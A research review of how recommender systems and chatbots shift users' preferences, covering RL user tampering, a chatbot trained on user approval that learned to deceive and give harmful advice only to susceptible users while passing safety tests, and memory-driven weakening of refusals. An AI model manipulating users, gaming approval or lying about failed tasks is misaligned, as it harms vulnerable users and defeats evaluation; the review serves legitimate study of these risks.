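*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a precise test for whether a system has learned to exploit its influence over people. The test compares the recommendations the system learned to make with those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two differ in any situation, the system is exploiting what the paper calls user tampering. This distinguishes a system that has learned to exploit changes in preferences from one that changes them only as a side effect. Researchers can run the test in a simulation but not on a real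 platform, where they can't switch off the effect of recommendations on people.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Users become more likely to click on articles from their own side after seeing articles from the other side. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

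A "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on an article from either of the other two sources. Thirty left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks. If ten right-wing articles came first and raised her chance of clicking on left-wing ones to 75 percent, the highest the simulation allows, she would click on about 1 of those ten and 15 of the twenty left-wing articles that followed, for a total of about 16 clicks.

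The recommender learned a strategy like this for users on both sides. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's side. In the second quarter it showed mostly articles from the opposing side, and in the second half mostly articles from the user's own side. For centrists, whom its choices could not polarize, it recommended what they already liked. The strategy also generalized to types of user who were not in the training data.

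The recommender could tamper only because the simulation contained a way to polarize people, so the experiment doesn't show how easily real users change. The gain from tampering was also small. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their recommender with a crude rule that tried sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the one that had done best, and the two earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training kept producing the harmful strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The result could also be encouraging, since a company in this position would lose little by ruling out tampering.

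A designer could also directly reward a system for manipulating users. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) studied simulated recommenders built to polarize or depolarize their users, but stresses that the work does not show anyone is doing this now.

### Estimating the shift before release

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it, then penalize changes they have no reason to trust. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method has to infer them from users' choices.

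The user's preferences at time *t* are a list of numbers *u*ₜ, and an item *x* is worth *u*ₜ·*x* to the user. The recommender offers a selection of items, and the chance that the user picks *x* is proportional to

(share of *x* in the selection) × *e*^(β *u*ₜ·*x*)

Here β measures how consistently the user picks what they value most. If two items are equally common and one is worth 1 more than the other, the user is about 2.7 times as likely to pick the better one as the other when β is 1, and about 55 times as likely when β is 4.

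The researchers train a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences, and the formula uses that estimate to predict the user's next choice. Training improves the estimates by comparing these predictions with what users actually chose. To test a new recommender, the researchers have it offer a selection, simulate the user's choice with the model, add that choice to the history and repeat. This forecasts how people's preferences would change under the new recommender before anyone has used it.

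They then need some way to decide which movements are acceptable. Instead of trying to define a bad change, Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they are fairly willing to trust, and measure how far the forecast departs from them. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is a "natural" shift, which they approximate by the way preferences would move if the user got a random feed. The distance is

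*D* = Σ (*u*ₜ·*x*ₜ − *u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ·*x*ₜ)

averaged over the choices the user might make. In effect, it compares how much the user values what they are watching with how much they would have valued it under the safe shift. Suppose an app has given a man a taste for street fights, and he now values each clip at 0.9. If he would have valued them at 0.2 after a random feed, each clip adds 0.7 to the distance.

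The penalized recommender maximizes a sum of three values for each chosen item: its value under the user's current preferences, under their initial preferences, and under the preferences a random feed would have produced. In the experiments, all three had equal weight.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know users' true preferences to check its estimates. These users gradually adopt preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, while giving some weight to their current ones. Each preference is a direction on a circle, and everyone starts near 130 degrees. The researchers made users choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people to either point.

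The table shows results over ten steps when the recommenders were trained directly on these users. The totals are from the paper and differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
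| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the one-step version. It also changed users' preferences so much that their eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The one-step recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but much less.

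The penalty kept preferences much closer to the safe shifts, but reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company might disagree, especially since 5.28 is lower than the ordinary one-step recommender's engagement. The size of the loss depends on the simulation, though, and Kasirzadeh and Evans found almost no loss in theirs.

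A real company would have to rely on the learned model, since it wouldn't know how its users really change. When the researchers trained long-horizon recommenders on the model's simulated users, the true totals were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, so the penalty still worked. But the model overestimated the unpenalized recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, which greatly understated the harm done by the worst system. It still ranked the penalized recommenders far above the unpenalized ones. On this evidence, such a model would be more useful for comparing two recommenders than for deciding whether either is safe.

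Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would manipulate preferences, and that real people are more complicated. Their baselines would also need changes before anyone used them for safety settings. Treating initial preferences as safe penalizes every change, including ones the user would welcome. A random feed drawn from everything above the floor would show gore to people who hate it, so the feed should probably be drawn from material within the user's chosen setting.

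The simulation also doesn't show that manipulation leads toward extreme content, because the circle it uses has no extreme end. A long-horizon system gains from users who are easy to please, who may or may not have extreme tastes. A man who likes ordinary fight videos is easy to please because there are millions of them. If he wants only the most violent clips the floor allows, the app may soon run out, and a long-horizon system could do better by interesting him in football. This incentive can drive a permissiveness ratchet only if extreme tastes are easier to satisfy than others on that platform.

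### Chatbots trained to win approval

A chatbot can learn to be permissive without planning far ahead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when training rewards users' approval, as it would if a company trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. Each round of training made Llama more likely to answer as it had in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and less likely to answer as it had in the worst-rated sixteenth.

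The simulated users asked for help with problems such as gambling or anger, advice about trying something risky, bookings that the software failed to make, and opinions on politics. At first, the model almost always behaved well, except in some conversations about risky choices. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging harmful habits, leaving out the dangers of risky choices, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreeing with extreme political views. In the worst scenarios about personal problems, the share of harmful behavior eventually reached 100 percent. Harmful behavior also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model.

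Realistically, not everyone with a gambling problem will reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so the researchers ran versions in which only some users did. Notes in the chatbot's memory hinted at who these users were. Even when they made up just 2 percent of the total, the model learned to give them harmful answers while treating everyone else appropriately.

In another version, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the model learned to tell them apart from a single clue unrelated to gullibility, the user's favorite color. When nothing distinguished the two groups at the start, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation and made more mistakes. In that version, 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with other users were harmful.

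The trained model in effect has an inferred safety setting that nobody designed, strict with most people and permissive with those who reward it. The experiment doesn't show that the model changed what anyone wanted. Training optimized only one or two replies ahead, and the users who approved of harmful answers did so from the start. Williams and colleagues call the model's behavior "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a user's values. Horizons of up to ten steps did not make the model much more harmful, but they attribute this to unstable training, so the result isn't good evidence that longer horizons are safe.

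Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped more, but it could also replace one harmful behavior with another. In the booking scenarios, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk people out of booking.

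Ordinary tests would probably miss the problem. After training, the model often scored no worse on public tests of toxic language or sycophancy (pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or good advice). When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the differences from the original model disappeared. Adding safety examples improved the scores without fixing the harmful behavior. A company could see approval rise and test results stay the same while its chatbot became dangerous for a small group.

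The results depend heavily on how the simulated users reacted. In the scenarios about risky choices, users who took the harmful option went on to have a good experience, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They did not test the effect on real people, partly because doing so would be unethical. They argue that a few real users probably do reward bad advice, and that a few are enough to produce the effect.

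Companies still have reasons to train on such reactions, because users provide them for free and satisfied users are good for business. Williams and colleagues cite reports that some chatbot makers already retrain their models on data from their users. A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), trained a chatbot partly on a prediction of which replies would get a "love" reaction. People tend to give this reaction at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2 percent with moderate training and 2.8 percent with aggressive training. In some cases the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn while the user was continuing the conversation.

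This failure is harmless and easy to notice, but it shows that training on users' reactions can reward something other than a good answer. The paper suggests pursuing "love" reactions only where a separate measure of helpfulness stays high. A similar rule might stop a chatbot from becoming more permissive just because users react well, provided the separate measure detects harm. In the booking scenarios, a filter used for the same purpose often failed to detect it.

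### Whether permissiveness pays

The company's own incentive is easier to test, because a company can change what it shows and measure what users do. A field experiment at Facebook provides evidence against the common suspicion that platforms tolerate borderline material because it keeps people engaged.

Kalimeris and colleagues used a classifier that estimates the probability that a video contains borderline nudity, which is mild material that Facebook's rules allow. They picked users for whom such videos averaged more than 25 percent of what they saw over a week. They put about 37,000 of these users in a treatment group and another 37,000 in a control group. For the treatment group, the system multiplied each borderline video's ranking score by 0.1. A video that scored 0.8 would drop to 0.08 and rank below an ordinary one that scored 0.1, but it would still be available.

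The experiment ran for three weeks. Both groups saw about the same amount of borderline material at the start, and the treatment group then saw progressively less. The treatment group's likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 percent overall. Facebook's own summary, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), gives the increase as 2 percent rather than up to 2 percent, and calls the results "highly encouraging".

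This is some of the best evidence on the company's incentive, because it comes from real users and includes a control group. The study also tested something very close to a personal safety setting that tightens automatically. In this case, at least, tightening didn't reduce interactions. If those users had wanted all the borderline videos they were getting, replacing them with other videos should have made the feed less engaging.

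The reported increase in interactions may have another explanation. People may watch a racy video to the end but hesitate to like it or comment on it where their friends can see. Replacing it with a cooking video could then produce more likes even if the user spent less time watching. A company that sells advertising may care more about watch time and return visits than about likes and comments. Kalimeris and colleagues describe their evidence on the trade-off with engagement as preliminary.

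A three-week test may also be too short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a permissive feed gets 3 percent more interactions per user than a strict one, but loses 2 percent of its users each month instead of 1 percent. Its total daily interactions would be about 2 percent higher than the strict feed's after three weeks, about equal after three months, and about 9 percent lower after a year. A company that ran only the short test would choose the permissive feed, even though the strict one would bring more interactions in the long run.

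The error can also go the other way. If people slowly develop a taste for stronger material, as the drift models assume, a permissive feed might do worse for the first month and better for years afterward. The Facebook experiment would have ended before this became visible. Its users also had a lot of borderline material in their feeds already, so some of them may have been tired of it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a company gains by introducing such material to people who have seen hardly any.

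A chatbot company's incentive to change what users want depends partly on how it makes money. If it sells advertising, more conversation gives it more chances to show ads, although advertisers may not want to appear next to gore or sex. If it charges a flat monthly subscription, each extra message uses computing power without adding revenue, so the company profits from renewals rather than heavier use. A permissive chatbot might increase renewals if strict competitors annoy people. But the company doesn't gain from escalation itself, and a user who asks for one violent story a week may be more profitable than one who asks for fifty.

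Investors' doubts about OpenAI's adult mode suggest that the commercial case for permissiveness can be weak. But the adult mode was planned as a public feature, which journalists and regulators could see. An inferred setting that loosened slowly for individual users would pose less risk to the company's reputation until someone noticed it.

Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and previously worked on AI policy at Meta, expects commercial pressure to grow. In a guest essay, *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, she argues that AI companies need so much money for computing power that they will look for new ways to earn it from what they know about their users. She thinks this could include using personal data to maximize engagement. She reasons from experience with social media and doesn't measure what chatbot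 companies do.

Bogen also describes an incentive that doesn't depend on advertising. Chatbots are similar enough that users can easily switch when a competitor releases a better one, but leaving a chatbot that has learned their habits and tastes means starting again. Companies therefore have a reason to build and keep detailed profiles. This incentive doesn't directly reward looser settings, since a profile that reliably keeps gore away from someone who hates it is just as hard to replace. But it makes a company less likely to offer a full reset, which is one of the things a user would need to reverse a setting that had drifted.

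## Do users' preferences change, and do they change back?

Even a full reset will keep a drifted setting from rising again only if the user's preferences haven't shifted too. Neither drift models nor scripted accounts can show whether they have. Researchers have now run several large experiments on people, but these were about political opinions and attachment to chatbots rather than gore or sex.

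### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X lets its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to test whether the algorithm's effects reverse. They asked active American users which feed they already had, then randomly assigned each person to one of the two for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The study, which 4,965 people completed, tested both switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed and switching it off for people who had been using the algorithmic one.

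Switching the algorithm on moved an index of attitudes toward policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off moved the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. About three times as many people took part in the second experiment as in the first, so it was large enough to detect a reversal.

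The table shows three of the results for all four groups.

| Result after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

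The people who stayed on the chronological feed have the lowest figure in every row. The other three groups had all used the algorithm recently, and their figures are close together.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain this. A user who likes a recommended post may follow its author, whose posts then also appear in the chronological feed until the user unfollows them. After seven weeks with the algorithm on, about 24 percent of the posts in people's chronological feeds were conservative, compared with about 15 percent for those who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts, so they continued to see those accounts' posts.

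If this explanation is right, the content a user sees can stay changed after the system that changed it is gone, even if the user's preferences never shifted. It would also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from switching their algorithms off. But nobody randomly removed the new follows to see whether opinions would move back. The comparison of chronological feeds also relies on the small share of participants who installed a browser extension.

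The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the two groups of users. The algorithmic feed is X's default, and 76 percent of participants were using it before the experiment. The other 24 percent had deliberately chosen the chronological feed, so they may have reacted unusually strongly to losing it. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups could differ in less visible ways, such as a desire for control. The researchers also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. Some participants whose algorithm was switched off may have used it for years, and seven weeks may be too short to undo its effects.

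Two other measures, partisanship and hostility toward the other party, did not change in either experiment. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. Nobody knows whether a taste for violent videos is more like an opinion on a current issue or a political identity in this respect.

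A political opinion also differs from an appetite for extreme content. Somebody can decide that an investigation is unfair without wanting to see angrier posts about it. The new follows are closer to an appetite, but the researchers classified accounts by political leaning and type, not by how extreme they were. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a system can cause a change, and fairly good evidence that switching the system off doesn't reverse it. It provides little evidence about whether the change is toward more extreme content.

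### Clearing what the system has learned

If part of the problem is stored in the account, a user should be able to clear it. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested how well clearing it works in TikTok's mobile app. They used scripted accounts, so anything that persisted was in the system's estimate rather than in a real person's preferences.

Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on its topic and skipping the rest. The topic soon made up 38 to 45 percent of the feed, compared with 1.5 to 8.5 percent for accounts that skipped everything. Kaplan and colleagues then copied each viewing history into several new accounts to try different ways of rejecting the topic from the same starting point.

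In a first test with cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16 percent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 percent for accounts that marked them "Not Interested", about the same as for an account with no history. So the "Not Interested" button works, at least for cooking. But TikTok puts it in the Share menu or behind a long press, and many users may never find it. Users who only skip the videos will get rid of them much more slowly.

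The researchers then had some of the accounts start watching the topic again. They counted it as a relapse if one of these accounts got significantly more videos on the topic than an account that kept rejecting them.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

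A relapse can happen without a ratchet, because a feed that responds to what users watch should also respond when they start watching a topic again. The researchers didn't compare how fast the topic came back with how fast it appears for a new account, which they would need to do to show that TikTok had retained the old interest.

The relapses show that "Not Interested" is weaker than a setting the user chooses. TikTok seems to treat it as evidence about the user, which later behavior can outweigh. Suppose a man trying to stop gambling marks thirty betting videos "Not Interested", then watches a few late one night. TikTok may start showing him betting videos again, whereas a switch that turned them off would still be off the next morning. Kaplan and colleagues did not test extreme content, and they caution that real users may get different results.

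### Wanting to talk to the chatbot again

Experiments with chatbots come closer to measuring whether people want more of something after trying it, because researchers can ask them directly. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. It then randomly assigned them a partner, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text conversation. Afterward, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

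Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that past experience shapes later choices. It worked in both directions, so it isn't a ratchet. In the paper's figures, people seem to have moved more toward humans than toward AI. About 68 percent of the people who talked to an AI had wanted one beforehand, and that share rose by only about two points. Among those who talked to a person, the share who wanted an AI fell from about 62 percent to 45.5 percent. This comparison is rough because the questions before and after differed slightly, but it shows no sign that the preference for AI is easier to gain than to lose.

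Some of the change probably came from people learning what an AI was like. After talking to one, they rated it as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Someone who underestimates a product, tries it and wants it again may have the same tastes as before. The same could be true of a user who tries a looser safety setting and keeps it.

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or open-ended conversation. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human. They could say yes to both.

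| Assigned conversations | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---:|---:|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Personal conversations changed preferences the most, and only they significantly reduced the wish to talk to a human. Open-ended conversations also made people significantly more likely to choose an AI than non-personal ones did, though only about a tenth of the open-ended ones were about emotional support. The paper's abstract omits this effect and says that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. A month of daily conversations about impersonal things made no difference.

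This is a shift in preferences, or at least in what people say they prefer, since the study didn't track whom they actually turned to for support. It also ended on day 28, so it can't show whether the preference faded once the daily conversations stopped. Like the X experiment, it measured a change in what people want but not whether they want anything more extreme.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

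Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the strength of what people got, which makes their trial more like a test of a setting. They wanted versions of one chatbot that differed in how hard they tried to befriend the user. To make them, the researchers identified a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. They then added some multiple of it while the model was running:

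*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

Here *h* is the model's internal activity, *v* is the direction and λ is the dose. The chatbot was very warm at λ = 1, it was cold and formal at λ = −1, and it behaved as usual at λ = 0.

The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

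The gap narrowed partly because of habituation, in which a repeated experience loses its effect. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like a chatbot they had at first found dull. A company that tested the two for a day would overestimate how much its users wanted the warm one.

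People also preferred a moderate dose, λ = 0.5, to the strongest one. A setting inferred from these ratings would have stopped at a moderate level instead of climbing to the maximum.

Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it, because people sometimes keep pursuing things they enjoy less and less. People with a warm chatbot were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than those with a cold one, and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Sadness at parting grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. If a company loosens a setting whenever users rate its content highly, the loosening should stop as they tire of it, but if the company goes by how often they come back, the loosening could continue long after they have stopped enjoying themselves.

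Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which they consider a signal of dependency. They estimate that the pattern appears in one additional person for every 23 who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, so most of the people who showed it would probably have shown it with a cold chatbot too.

The trial has little evidence on whether these changes reverse. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation, and the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship a month later. The researchers didn't follow the main group after its month of daily use, so they couldn't tell whether changes in that group lasted.

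The trial also kept each person's chatbot at a fixed level of warmth. Someone who tired of a moderately warm chatbot couldn't ask for a warmer one, so the trial can't show what people do when a level of warmth stops satisfying them.

### How habituation can end escalation or drive it

Whether a bored user stops or moves on to something stronger depends on what has worn off. Suppose that a person's enjoyment of a clip with violence level *v* is

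enjoyment = *a**v* − *b**v*²

where *a* measures how exciting they find violence and *b* how distasteful. Distaste grows faster than excitement, so enjoyment peaks at *v* = *a*/2*b*. With *a* = 8 and *b* = 1, the person's favorite level is 4.

If repeated viewing reduces the excitement by a quarter, the favorite level falls from 4 to 3, and a setting that follows it should tighten. If it reduces the distaste by a quarter, the favorite level rises to about 5.3. If it reduces both by a quarter, the favorite level stays at 4, but the person enjoys it less and may watch less. The excitement could also wear off only for the kinds of clips the person has already seen, which would make unfamiliar ones more attractive by comparison.

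Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s with pornography found signs of several of these effects. In the earliest, 23 young men spent 90 minutes a day for three weeks with pornographic films and reading material. According to *Pornography*, their interest and physical response declined, and they still described pornography as boring eight weeks later. Their excitement seems to have worn off, which would end escalation.

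Zillmann disputes that conclusion in *Effects of Prolonged Consumption of Pornography* (1986), a review for a US Surgeon General's workshop. The men had a limited choice of films and may have run out of new ones. They also had to record what they watched, so they may have avoided looking too eager. Zillmann accepts that their physical response declined, and notes that it had only partly recovered after eight weeks without treatment.

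Zillmann's experiment with Jennings Bryant points toward escalation. Once a week for six weeks, men and women watched films of ordinary consensual sex. Their physical response to such material weakened, but their response to films of sadomasochism and bestiality, which they had not watched during those weeks, did not. Exposure also reduced their repulsion, and they rated the unusual films more favorably, though not the ordinary ones. These effects were still present two weeks after the last session. In terms of the formula, excitement had declined only for the familiar material, while distaste had declined more widely. Zillmann and Bryant later reported that heavy exposure also led people to prefer watching the unusual material.

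This is direct evidence that content can change what people want in the direction a ratchet requires. But the researchers chose what the participants watched, whereas people at home can stop or choose something else. The experiments were also short, and much of the evidence for escalation comes from one research team. The experiments show that habituation can lead to escalation, but they don't measure how often it does.

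### Following people for years

Evidence on violent material is mixed, and little of it addresses whether people come to want more. Zillmann describes an experiment by Daniel Linz in which men watched one violent film a day for five days. Films shown on the last day disturbed them less and seemed less violent than the same films did to men who saw them on the first day. *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect*, by contrast, reports that playing a violent game didn't dull people's emotional reactions to violence. *Desensitized gamers?* notes that research on violent games has either compared players at one point in time or tested short-term effects.

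Some studies follow children for many years without measuring whether their viewing preferences change. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* links violent television before school age to aggression in boys 11 years later, but aggression doesn't necessarily mean a boy wants to watch more violent films.

People who think they have a problem with pornography often describe escalation. In *Clarifying and extending our understanding of problematic pornography use*, participants commonly said they had needed more intense material over time because milder material no longer affected them. These accounts are plausible, but they rely on memory and come from people whose use had become a problem. People who got bored and stopped would probably not have taken part.

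de Roos and Willkomm (2026), in *Crossing the Line*, surveyed 228 men aged 18 to 35 who watched pornography. For each category, they multiplied how often a man watched it by how little it aroused him:

escalation = frequency × (4 − arousal)

Both ratings run from 0 to 4. The idea is that people who keep watching things that don't arouse them may have become desensitized. But a man who has moved from mild to violent pornography and now finds the violent kind highly arousing gets a score of zero for it, while a man who often watches mild material that bores him gets a high score. The highest average scores were for mainstream content. De Roos and Willkomm acknowledge that a definitive test would have to follow people over time.

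Landripet, Buško and Štulhofer (2019) describe their study, *Testing the content progression thesis*, as the first longitudinal test of the idea. They surveyed 248 boys from high schools in and around Zagreb up to five times over two years, starting at an average age of 16. In each survey, the boys said how often they used pornography and whether the material they usually used showed someone who seemed to be coerced or in pain.

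The boys' use of pornography rose slightly, but their reported preference for coercive or violent material fell from 8.1 percent at the first survey to 4.6 percent at the fourth. Boys whose use grew faster were no more likely to move toward such material. *Do Porn Users Seek Out More Extreme Content Over Time?* (Lehmiller, 2020) concludes that the results challenge the popular view that users necessarily build up tolerance. It also notes that the study left out women and covered only a narrow range of extreme content.

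The result is the best long-term evidence against escalation, but it isn't strong. The decline amounts to roughly ten boys in this sample. The survey also relied on the boys to recognize coercion and pain. Linz's participants perceived less violence in films after watching them for only five days, so a boy who had become desensitized might answer "no" about material he would once have called violent. His reported preference would then fall even if what he watched stayed the same or became more violent.

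An average can also hide people who move in opposite directions. Landripet and colleagues cite another study, in which pornography use rose strongly among 22 percent of boys over 18 months and fell among 20 percent. In their own data, the preference for violent material declined less among the boys who used pornography most at the start. Escalation might be limited to a few very heavy users, but the sample was too small to examine them separately.

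## Does remembering the user weaken a chatbot's safeguards?

A chatbot's safeguards could loosen even for a user whose tastes never change. If the chatbot stores ordinary facts about her life and uses them to interpret later requests, it may answer something it would have refused from a stranger. This can happen without her choosing a looser setting or the company designing a rule to loosen it. In 2026, several research groups tested this fairly directly, mostly by running the same model with and without memory.

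### How a chatbot remembers

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Long-term memory is separate software that saves text and later adds some of it to the model's input. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe the usual process:

*M* = Extract(past conversations)

*R* = Retrieve(new request, *M*)

answer = Model(new request, *R*)

The software extracts short statements from past conversations, such as "the user hikes with her dogs", and stores them in a memory bank *M*. When the user sends a new request, the software retrieves *R*, the stored statements closest in meaning to that request. The model then uses both the request and those statements to write an answer.

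*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude usually seem to put a fixed set of memories into the model's instructions at the start of each conversation, instead of searching through stored memories. ChatGPT may save a memory after any message, while Claude saves them at the end of a session. Some AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks, write notes in files and read them later.

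### The same requests with and without memory

In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test called PS-Bench around ten fictional users. They gave five memory systems (LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU) each user's chat history about routines, hobbies, work and plans. They sent five models 750 harmful requests in eight categories, including self-harm, sexual content, hate speech and financial crime. Each model answered each request once without memory and once with each memory system, which added three memories to the request.

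An automatic judge counted an answer as harmful if the answer went along with the request and gave details that could help someone do harm. Its labels matched those of human raters on 96.3 percent of 160 sampled answers. The table shows the harmful-answer rates.

| Model | Without memory | With memory, lowest to highest |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
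| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The rate rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. The smallest relative increase was 15.8 percent, and the largest more than tripled DeepSeek's rate. Because the requests stayed the same, these increases come from how the system uses what it has stored.

Some of the requests, such as those for insults or sexual material, fall partly within the range that a personal setting could adjust. Others, such as the financial requests, should be refused whatever the setting. GPT-4o's harmful-answer rate rose from 26 percent to between 42 and 51 percent for sexual requests, and from 5 percent to between 20 and 26 percent for financial requests. Memory therefore also seems to weaken the safeguards that users should not be able to adjust.

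### Why harmless memories matter

Guo and colleagues attribute the increase to "intent legitimation". A model decides whether to refuse partly by working out what the user is trying to do, and harmless memories can lead it to infer a harmless purpose. In one example, a user's memories were about hiking, and the model treated a dangerous request as a question about campfires.

To test this explanation, Guo and colleagues wrote conversations about irritability, depression, disease, money trouble or loneliness and added them to the users' histories. Harmful answers increased mainly when the added theme matched the request, such as money trouble with a request about financial crime. They conclude that this match matters more than the amount of memory.

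Their appendix complicates that conclusion. When the researchers increased the number of memories added to each request from one to ten, GPT-4o-mini's harmful-answer rate rose from 25.1 to 31.2 percent with LDAgent and from 26.4 to 31.9 percent with MemOS. So the number of memories the model reads at once does matter, though the size of the stored history may matter less. After the researchers added the themed conversations, GPT-4o's average rate with LDAgent rose only from 28.6 to 29.2 percent, and the larger Qwen model's fell from 23.0 to 22.1 percent. With A-Mem, averages rose by two to four points, mostly because of privacy leaks. But the researchers added only five conversations to each user's history of about 27.

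The safeguards weakened further when LDAgent and MemOS also supplied a written description of the user. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from about 28 percent to 34 and 35 percent, with especially large increases for self-harm and medical requests. Wu and colleagues had found that facts about the user, particularly about mental health, made advice safer. The two results are compatible, because a profile could improve the answer to an ambiguous question about stress while making the model more likely to comply with a plainly dangerous request.

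Guo and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Qwen3-8B. They found a direction that separates typical harmful requests from harmless ones, and adding memories moved harmful requests toward the harmless end. This fits their explanation, but any innocent text might have the same effect, since they compared memories with no memories rather than with equally long text unrelated to the user. In one of their examples, the model gave a harmful answer about workshop equipment after memories of hiking, biking and camping, which are not closely related to the request in theme.

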